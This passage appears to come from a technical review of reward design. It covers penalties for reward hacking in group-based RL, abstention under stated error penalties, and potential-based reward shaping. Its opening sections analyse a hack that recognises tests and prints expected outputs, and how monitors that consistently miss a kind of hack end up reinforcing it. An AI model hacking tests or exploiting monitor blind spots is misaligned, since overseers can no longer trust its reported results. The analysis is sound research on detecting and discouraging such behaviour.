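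Suppose a model writes four programs for a coding problem, and they score 1, 1, 0 and 0. One of the two that pass is a hack that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. A *monitor*, meaning any check that flags hacking, catches it, and the designer subtracts a penalty with weight w. With w = 0.6, the rewards are 1, 0.4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.35. The advantages are:

Honest solution: 1 − 0.35 = +0.65

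Hack: 0.4 − 0.35 = +0.05

Each failed program: 0 − 0.35 = −0.35

The hack has lost more than half its reward, but the update still makes it more likely. Its advantage is (2 − 3w)/4, so the update makes the hack less likely only if the penalty w is greater than 2/3.

In general, the penalty has to bring the hack's reward below the average reward of the responses that didn't hack. If a fraction q of those responses are correct and the rest fail, the break-even penalty weight is 1 − q.

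| Group of four | q | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 1 honest solution, 2 failures | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 hack, 3 failures | 0 | 1 |
| 3 hacks, 1 failure | 0 | 1 |
| 3 hacks, 1 honest solution | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hacks | none left | no weight works |

When most of the group hacks, the penalty's effect depends on the other responses. If there is one honest solution among three hacks, any penalty works, because the hacks then score below the honest solution. But a group of mostly hacks is more likely on a problem that the model can't solve honestly. The break-even weight there is 1, at which a hack ties with a failure and the group produces no update, so the weight has to be larger. If all four responses hack and the monitor catches them all, the penalty cancels out. A weight tuned on problems of medium difficulty can therefore be too small on hard ones, where the incentive to hack is strongest.

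The break-even weight rises further when the monitor misses some hacks. If the monitor catches a share d of hacks, a hack earns 1 − wd on average and the break-even weight becomes (1 − q)/d. For the group in the first row of the table, a monitor that catches half of all hacks doubles the break-even weight from 0.67 to 1.33.

A larger penalty can discourage hacking on average and still reinforce the hacks that the monitor misses. Take a group with one caught hack, one missed hack and two failures. At w = 2 the rewards are −1, 1, 0 and 0, and the missed hack has an advantage of +1. At w = 4 the caught hack lowers the mean reward to −0.5, which raises the missed hack's advantage to +1.5. If the monitor misses hacks at random, the larger penalty still reduces hacking overall, because the caught hack's advantage falls from −1 to −2.5. But if the monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, the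 larger penalty reinforces that kind more strongly.

False alarms set an upper limit on the penalty weight. If a monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest solutions, an honest solution earns less reward on average than a failure once the weight exceeds 10.

### Weak signals

A penalty above break-even pushes behaviour in the right direction, but sometimes too weakly to matter. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected update from one prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards across the model's possible responses to that prompt. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by a factor of 100. The limit doesn't depend on the average reward, so a model learns just as slowly when its responses are all equally bad as when they are all equally good.

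They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a set of seven text-generation tasks, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small models by current standards. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts for which rewards were poor and hardly varied, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to them. Raising the learning rate, sampling responses more randomly and adding an entropy bonus did not adequately fix the problem. A short phase of training on good example responses worked better. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts gave 96% of the benefit of examples for all of them.

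A bigger penalty speeds up learning only if responses to the same prompt already differ in whether they incur it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the division in the original GRPO makes updates more sensitive to the relative order of rewards than to their absolute size. A group scoring 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 gets the same advantages as one scoring 1, 1, 0 and 0. The division therefore preserves the effect of a small but accurate difference, but it amplifies a meaningless one just as much.

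Preference reward models raise the same problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives its responses nearly equal scores, even if the ranking is correct. A less accurate reward model can therefore produce faster improvement if its scores are more spread out. The spread also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

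### Improvement under random rewards

Some models have improved even when the reward carried no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

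Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a cap on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token at 50% can rise by 10 points, while a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already does often. In this case, the share of responses in which the model wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%.

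Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the cap. Accuracy often rose without it and sometimes fell when it was in place. The cap affected no more than 0.2% of tokens during training, and they calculated that its effect on the update was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary reward term's. The cap made the model's output less varied, but they found no reliable link between variety and accuracy.

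A second possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before the experiment. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. The rewards might therefore have helped the model recall what it had already memorised.

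Chen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, the strength of the model. A Llama model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 also improved under random rewards, while a smaller Qwen maths model didn't improve as much. They argue that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so a coin flip has fewer chances to reward one. But on average, a coin flip favours neither right nor wrong answers, however strong the model is. Their calculation explains why a very accurate model fluctuates less, but not why accuracy should rise.

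Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it trains on. They took two snapshots of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main text training and one from slightly later, after training on more specialised material had begun. They trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. With responses written by the earlier snapshot, the earlier snapshot gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. With responses written by the later snapshot, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The difference between the snapshots can't come from which wrong answers were rewarded, because those were the same for both. Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the test used newly generated arithmetic problems.

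Mao and colleagues conclude that training can bring out abilities a model has but rarely uses, even if the reward doesn't identify them. But random rewards are an unreliable way to do this. The best of 16 runs of the later snapshot with the earlier one's responses went from 13.5% to 80%, though the average gain across the 16 was only 4.5 points. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm.

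A rise in accuracy after adding a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, particularly on an old benchmark. A better test is to train a second model with the same penalties shuffled randomly among its responses. There is less reason to doubt the abstention results of Mohamadi and colleagues, because a random signal is unlikely to produce abstention rates that rise with every increase in k.

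### Asking what the reward treats as equal

A penalty can be large enough to work and still reflect the wrong priorities. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking for this before training by finding the mix of outcomes that earns the same reward as a safe alternative, then asking whether people would also consider the two equal.

In their driving example, the safe alternative is a car that stays idle, and the gamble is a trip that ends in either success or a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing a 10-kilometre trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing costs 90. If c is the chance of a crash, driving and parking are equal when:

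10(1 − c) − 90c = 0, so c = 0.1

Even a penalty nine times the size of the reward makes driving worthwhile for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in ten, which is about one crash every 100 kilometres. If the public would accept no more than one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 1,000,000.

Knox and colleagues express the result in kilometres per collision, which can be compared with the risk that people find acceptable. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that most of the reward functions they tested failed this check and two others. The other two checks were whether the function ranks outcomes as people would and whether it rewards driving habits instead of results.

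The same calculation gives the answer threshold for a language model. With k = 10, ten right answers and one wrong one score the same as eleven abstentions. A hospital could ask its doctors whether they would accept that exchange for questions about drug doses. They could judge that more easily than whether k should be 10 or 50.

Mohamadi and colleagues recommend choosing k by experiment, based on the errors and abstentions of trained models. Knox and colleagues, however, warn that adjusting a reward until behaviour improves has unexamined consequences. They would use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better or to tune a separate shaping reward.

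A designer can address both concerns by separating the actual harm of an error from the training penalty, k. The designer first sets a value for the harm with the indifference check, then trains models with several values of k and scores them all using that fixed value. The best k may differ from it. In the maths experiment, with the harm set at 2, the model trained at k = 1 scored 0.753 and the one trained at k = 2 scored 0.749, which is practically a tie. On the logic puzzles, the model trained at k = 20 ended up abstaining on every question, so a designer who set the harm at 20 would have done far better to train at k = 10.

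## Stating a penalty in the prompt

An error can do more harm on one question than on another, so a developer might prefer to train one model and state the penalty for an error in each prompt. In most experiments so far, though, models have responded to stated penalties weakly or not at all, and how the prompt offers the option to abstain has mattered more than the size of the penalty.

Some prompts state the penalty k directly. Others give the answer threshold t and award t points for abstaining, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Moon points out that an earlier preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 instead of 3 for the 75% threshold. With a penalty of 2, an answer that is 70%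 likely to be right earns 0.1 points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining even though 70% is below the stated threshold.

### Do leading models abstain more when errors cost more?

Mohamadi and colleagues tested stated penalties on 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, from six developers. They used school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions from medical exams (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In every prompt except the controls, they stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 and told the model to maximise its expected reward.

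On the maths problems, the models almost never abstained at any penalty, and their error rate barely changed. Because they got 85–96% of the problems right, answering everything scored better than answering nothing until the penalty reached about 6 for the weakest model and 24 for the strongest. But at a penalty of 100, even a model that is right 96% of the time loses about 3 points per question by always answering.

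On the medical questions, no model abstained in roughly 70,000 responses, although "I don't know" was one of the listed options. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%, so a model that always answers would lose points on average once the penalty exceeds about 16 for the best model and 2 for the worst.

Some models nearly abstained but answered anyway. On one ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, continued with "But if forced to choose", and gave a wrong number.

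The science questions were an exception. GPT-4o raised its abstention rate from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These increases are real but much too small. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident, and no model got more than about three-quarters of these questions right.

Other teams have found clearer responses, which Moon summarises. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. They still did worse than a model that never answers, which would score 0. With a right answer earning 1, they scored between −0.05 and −0.31 per question at a penalty of 3, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at a penalty of 9. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues, in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*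 (2025), likewise found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in a way that maximised their reward. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o erred towards caution, abstaining on 47% of questions when the prompt set the threshold at only 10%.

The claim that leading models ignore stated penalties altogether is too strong. Question difficulty may explain part of the difference, since a model that is nearly always right has little reason to abstain. The scoring rule may explain another part, since Kalai and colleagues offer a reward for abstaining, and Zong and colleagues (2026) found that models respond much more to such a reward than to the penalty for errors.

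### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

A model might answer too often because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it ignores that chance when deciding. To distinguish these causes, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models decide whether to answer and state their confidence, with stated penalties of up to 100. Its main measure, *policy consistency*, is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the one its stated confidence implies.

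Suppose a model states 70% confidence and answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10. The threshold is 91%, so answering is inconsistent with its stated confidence. By the model's estimate, answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. Dividing that loss by 1 + k, which is 11 here, gives 0.21, the gap between the model's confidence and the threshold.

The researchers tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The results below are averages over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are adjusted for the size of the penalty. A model that always abstained would score 0.

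| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied to its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

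In the last column, Wang and colleagues ignored the model's decision and kept its answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold. All ten models did better this way, so their confidence contained useful information that their decisions didn't reflect. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right.

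But the models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy averaged 73 percentage points. Even with the threshold applied, none of the ten models scored better than it would have by always abstaining (GPT-5 nano's score was −0.004 before rounding). Overconfidence can also inflate policy consistency, because a model that always claims 99% certainty is perfectly consistent when it answers everything at a penalty of 50. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten and the worst score in the last column.

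### What following a threshold requires

Moon breaks compliance with a stated threshold into three requirements:

1. Abstaining must be an available reply.
2. The model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
3. The model must have a usable estimate of that probability, and must use it.

A sentence such as "you may say 'I abstain'" only permits the model to abstain. It could still greatly raise the abstention rate, and an evaluator who looked only at that rate might conclude that the model was following the threshold.

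Moon tested the requirements on 12 versions of small open models, covering three training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The questions were short and factual, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The basic prompt included the score for abstaining and an instruction to abstain if the model's chance of being right was below the threshold. A second version added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

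| Abstention rate (%) | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line only | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

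At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the penalty ninefold, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should increase abstention.

The flat result is unlikely to be a ceiling effect, even though a rate of 93% leaves little room to rise. In Moon's tests of other models, four abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the line, and none rose by more than 3.4 points.

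Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold held at 0.75, abstention was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule, 10% with another, and 24% when the rule was stated as a 3-point penalty. It was 55% when the prompt gave no threshold but asked the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, which suggests that the extra line worked by naming the reply rather than by making replies short.

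Naming the reply doesn't always work, however. The medical questions in the Mohamadi experiment listed "I don't know" as option E, and the 11 larger models never chose it. The effect probably depends on the model and the type of question.

### Decisions that reverse as the threshold rises

A change in how often a model declines overall can hide inconsistent decisions on individual questions. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 because its chance of being right is below 0.5, it should also decline that question at a threshold of 0.9.

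Moon checked each question at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the extra line, the share of questions with at least one such reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across models and averaged 13.5%. OLMo 3 had by far the most, at 30–40%. A model that applied the rule to a fixed estimate of its chance of being right could not have produced these reversals, but the stated threshold might have changed that estimate, and some reversals may be noise.

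With the extra line, reversals nearly disappeared (0.2–7.6% of questions). This makes the flat abstention rates harder to interpret, because a model that gave itself less than a 50% chance of being right on almost every question would be following the rule if it abstained on almost all of them at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the final OLMo 3 model abstained on 483 of 500 questions, and it got 32% of those right when forced to answer. If it was following the rule, its estimates were too low, because a policy based on better estimates answered 46% of the questions on average across the 12 models, with 71% accuracy.

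### Giving the model the probability

For each of 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, added the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Because the prompt supplies the probability, a poor estimate can't explain a failure. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. It should abstain at both thresholds if the probability is 20% and give the answer at both if it is 95%.

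Moon combined these cases into a score that is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037. The final OLMo 3 model responded in the right direction, but too little. The stated probability at which it was equally likely to give or withhold its answer should have risen from 0.5 to 0.9, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.68. For Tulu 3, this probability fell.

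A model with exactly the right thresholds would score only 0.22 if its responses changed gradually around them. The responses of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the models' own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, so the test doesn't fully isolate their use of the threshold.

The average rose to 0.18 when Moon removed the actual question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract. Some larger models did well even with their own answer in view. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, yet both were among the models whose abstention on real questions hardly changed with the threshold. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt evidently doesn't always apply the comparison to its own answers.

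For the third requirement, Moon tested whether the models declined the right questions. Moon showed each model its answer in a fresh chat and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The models' own choices of which questions to decline lost about 7 more right answers per 100 questions declined than choices based on that probability would have. This result is fragile, because the difference ranged across models from 29 fewer right answers lost by the model's own choices to 19 more, and it nearly vanished when Moon counted only questions whose answer stayed the same between prompts.

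These experiments cover small models and short factual questions. Models in the main set have 3 to 8 billion parameters, the largest model tested has 32 billion, and two of the four model families share nearly the same later training. Kalai and colleagues saw abstention rise with the threshold in frontier models, but Moon's four final models showed no detectable rise on a revised version of the same question set. The finding that wording can matter more than the threshold is well supported for small models, but for frontier models it is only a reason to test wording and threshold separately.

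### Evidence from the newest models

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions have no proper answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise, and the model should refuse them. Each error has its own penalty, which the researchers derived from language models' rankings of how serious a mistake would be. These rankings agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.71). The benchmark doesn't appear to tell the models the penalties, so it measures how well their default caution matches the seriousness of the possible errors, not whether they respond to a stated penalty.

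The scoring also deducts 2 points for refusing a question that has an answer, which makes answering worthwhile at lower confidence. If an error loses L points, answering has at least as high an expected score as refusing when the chance of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). For an error penalty of 10, that is 73%, compared with 91% when refusing has no penalty.

More capable models didn't reliably make better decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, the highest proportion among the GPT models, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5. But it refused only 62.4% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which refused 91.9% of those questions, had the best overall score of the 20 models. With extended reasoning turned on, all four models tested answered more questions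 correctly but refused fewer of the questions they should have refused.

Lei and colleagues also compared two additions to the prompt, and their results resemble Moon's. A hint about refusing raised the overall scores of all four models tested by 0.07 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. An instruction to consider the risk of each question before answering raised the scores of two models by 0.10 and 0.14, but those of the other two by only 0.004 and 0.012.

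### Training one model to follow many penalties

If models don't respond to stated penalties on their own, a developer can try to train them to. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by drawing the penalty for each training prompt at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, but the resulting model responded only weakly.

The mathematics suggests why the number is hard to learn from. If a policy ignores the stated penalty, its average reward over the five values is:

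(share right) − 3.6 × (share wrong)

because 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. Training can therefore make good progress by finding one policy suited to a penalty of 3.6, and only the remaining gain depends on reading the prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a fixed penalty of 3.6, it did slightly better than the one that saw the varying penalties. They suggest that training treated the variation partly as noise.

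Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning, and their model didn't adapt to it either, according to Moon and to Mohamadi and colleagues.

Moon tried direct instruction instead of rewards. Each training example paired one of 2,276 trivia questions with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and the target reply was an answer only if OLMo 3's estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%. The model had few examples of answering at a strict threshold, because at 0.9 the target reply was an answer for only 3.3% of the questions.

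Training at four thresholds worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at the unseen 0.75, and its decisions reversed on only 0.1% of questions. It scored higher than always abstaining would have at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75. This was a single run with more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

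Both versions depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the four-threshold model answer 93% of questions at the 0.75 threshold. A model trained this way could lose nearly all of its learned caution when a user asks for a short reply.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Another remedy is to have ordinary software, instead of the model, withhold any answer whose estimated chance of being right is below the threshold. Raising the threshold then never lets more answers through, however the prompt is worded.

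An intermediate approach has the model do every step itself, but separately. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found that models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected reward in separate steps. The instruction that failed in Wang and colleagues' study suggests that telling a model to use its confidence isn't enough.

Whether an external threshold helps depends on how accurate the estimate is. Moon used the probability that a model gave to "true" when asked about its own answer, then corrected it using questions with known answers. For example, if answers with a raw estimate of 95% are right 60% of the time, the correction changes 95% to 60%. The scores below compare this method with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 small models. Scores are per question, and always abstaining scores 0.

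| Threshold (penalty) | Answered with the line | Answered with the external threshold | Score with the line | Score with the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (k = 1) | 7% | 46% | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| 0.75 (k = 3) | 9% | 17% | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 (k = 9) | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | +0.01 |

The external threshold controlled how many questions the models answered, but it clearly improved the score only at the lowest penalty. The difference at 0.75 could be due to chance, and the difference at 0.9 would disappear if about three replies per model were graded differently. Even at 0.5, a perfect estimate would have scored 0.47.

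The correction must also be fitted on questions like those the model will face. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the models answered too often and did worse than always abstaining. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was overcautious but still beat the line at 0.5. The amount of labelled data mattered too. For OLMo 3 at 0.75, a correction based on 100 labelled questions did worse than always abstaining, while one based on 200 did better. A developer needs at least 200 checked answers from the intended use and must run an extra query for every answer.

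Training the model to state better confidence might reduce that work, but it isn't dependable either. When Moon tried it with OLMo 3, two of the three models stated 29% confidence for nearly every answer. The same method worked on Qwen2.5-7B in one run. Fixed-penalty training remains the stronger option when the penalty for errors is high and known in advance. It beat a confidence threshold at high penalties in the Mohamadi maths experiment.

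### How to test whether a model follows a stated penalty

An evaluator needs a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those in the intended use. The test has four parts.

A test needs to vary the wording and the penalty separately to show which one affects abstention. This means running every question under at least two wordings, one of which names the abstention reply, and combining each wording with no penalty rule and with penalties of 1, 3 and 9. If abstention changes with the wording but not with the penalty, the model isn't responding to the stakes. Graders also need to judge what each reply means, not just search for set phrases. With Moon's basic prompt, more than a third of the replies that counted as abstentions didn't say so in the first sentence.

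One check is to count reversals, which are questions that the model declines at a low penalty and answers at a higher one. If the model samples its replies randomly, running the same prompt several times shows how often its decisions change when the penalty doesn't. When Moon sampled five replies from OLMo 3 at one threshold, all five decisions agreed on only 45% of questions.

Forbidding abstention in one run and recording the accuracy shows what the model could have achieved. This baseline matters because a model that is right on 40% of questions and one that is right on 90% should abstain at very different rates under the same penalty. Supplying the probability of being right, as Moon did, helps to show whether a failure comes from bad estimates or from not applying the threshold.

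**The baseline is always abstaining, which scores 0.** A model's score is the share of right answers minus k times the share of wrong ones, where k is the penalty. A score below 0 means the user would have been better off with no answers. A score above 0 doesn't prove that the model followed the stated penalty. With Moon's basic prompt, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored +0.33 at a penalty of 3, but it abstained on 40% of questions at a penalty of 1 and 37% at a penalty of 9, when a higher penalty should have made it abstain more.

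## Rewarding intermediate progress without changing the goal

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an untrained system may never reach it. If a task takes ten specific moves in a row and an agent picks each move at random from seven options, it succeeds about once in 280 million attempts. Every other attempt gets a reward of 0, so the reward produces no update.

Designers add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called *reward shaping*. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on DoorKey-8×8, a small simulated maze in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. After 3,000 attempts, agents rewarded only at the goal succeeded 2.3% of the time, while agents that also received hand-written bonuses along the way succeeded every time.

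Bonuses meant to speed up learning can also lead an AI system to learn the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly.

### How a progress bonus creates a loop

Suppose a robot can move between two states, A and B, and the goal is one move beyond B. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each entry to B. A robot that steps back and forth enters B on every second move and collects the bonus for ever. With a discount of 0.9, starting from A, the loop returns:

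1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26

Going straight to a goal worth 1 returns only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The goal would have to be worth more than about 4.7 to beat the loop.

Taking the bonus back whenever the robot leaves B almost solves the problem. The robot gains 1 on entering and loses 1 on leaving, but the loss comes one move later and counts for only 0.9, so each cycle still gives the robot a net reward of 0.1.

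Another option is to give the bonus only once per attempt. This removes the loop, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which route scores highest. For instance, a one-time bonus for picking up a key can make an agent fetch the key when the door is already open.

### The potential-based form

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s' then earns an extra reward of:

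F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two moves in the loop earn:

A to B: 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

B to A: 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1

The second move comes one step later, so the discounted sum over a cycle is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The robot therefore gains nothing by repeating the cycle, however many times it does so.

The proof extends this cancellation to any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted shaping rewards for the first three moves are:

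[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. After T moves, the same cancellation, known as telescoping, leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, so:

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

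Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀), from the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best. When moves have random outcomes, the equation holds for each possible sequence and therefore for the average return.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) write in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who knows nothing about a task's rewards and transitions can guarantee that added rewards won't change the optimal policy only by using potential-based shaping or something equivalent to it.

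### Conditions for the guarantee

**End states need a potential of zero.** If an attempt ends after T moves, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and it can differ between policies that end in different states. Setting Φ to 0 wherever an attempt can end removes this term. Müller and Kudenko stress that this also applies to attempts cut off by a time limit.

This is where the bonus for the pacing robot in the four-square corridor went wrong. A bonus of 0.2 per move is equivalent to a potential of −2 on every square, because 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2. But if the charger ends the attempt and has a potential of 0, the bonus for moving onto it should be 0 − (−2) = 2, not 0.2. With that correction, the direct route returns 2.81 and pacing forever returns 2, so the direct route leads by 0.81, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

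**Potentials that depend on the action need a correction.** A designer may want to encourage turning left in a certain state, which requires a potential Φ(s, a) for each action a. The same telescoping now subtracts Φ(s, a) from the return. Because Φ(s, a) differs between actions, this can change which action has the highest return. Suppose the original returns for two actions are 1.0 and 0.8, and their potentials are 0.5 and 0. The shaped returns are 0.5 and 0.8, so the worse action now has the higher return. To correct this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

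**Potentials that change during training must still cancel.** Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it received on entering. Suppose the robot enters B when Φ(B) is 1, and the designer then lowers Φ(B) to 0.5. If the robot loses only 0.5 on leaving, the cycle yields a net discounted reward of 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, so the robot can again gain reward by repeating it.

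### A guarantee that failed, and its replacements

People often find it easier to give advice ("go right or down") than to write a potential function. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any advice, expressed as a reward, and learns a potential from it during training. They claimed that if this potential started at zero, the optimal policy wouldn't change and the agent wouldn't need to add anything back.

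Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The learned potential depends on the action, so the agent has to add back the potential's current value at every move. The original derivation added back the initial value, zero, which is correct only for the first move. The flaw also shows up in the method's own equations. Once the potential has settled, γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals the advice, so the agent receives the advice as an ordinary bonus, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

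To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a four-square grid, with advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. Averaged over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method never settled on the shortest path, even when they made more random moves early in training. The 2015 experiments had used only good advice, so the problem couldn't have appeared in them.

Adding back the current potential restored the optimal policy, but good advice then slowed learning. The potential kept changing, so the amount the agent added back no longer matched the amount used in its earlier rewards.

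Their replacement, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the original reward and another from the advice, and combines them only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to 0, after which the advice has no direct influence on the agent's choices. Agents recovered from bad advice on the four-square grid, and they learned faster with good advice on a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task. But the researchers faded out bad advice over 5 attempts and good advice over 50, which a designer can't do without knowing whether the advice is good.

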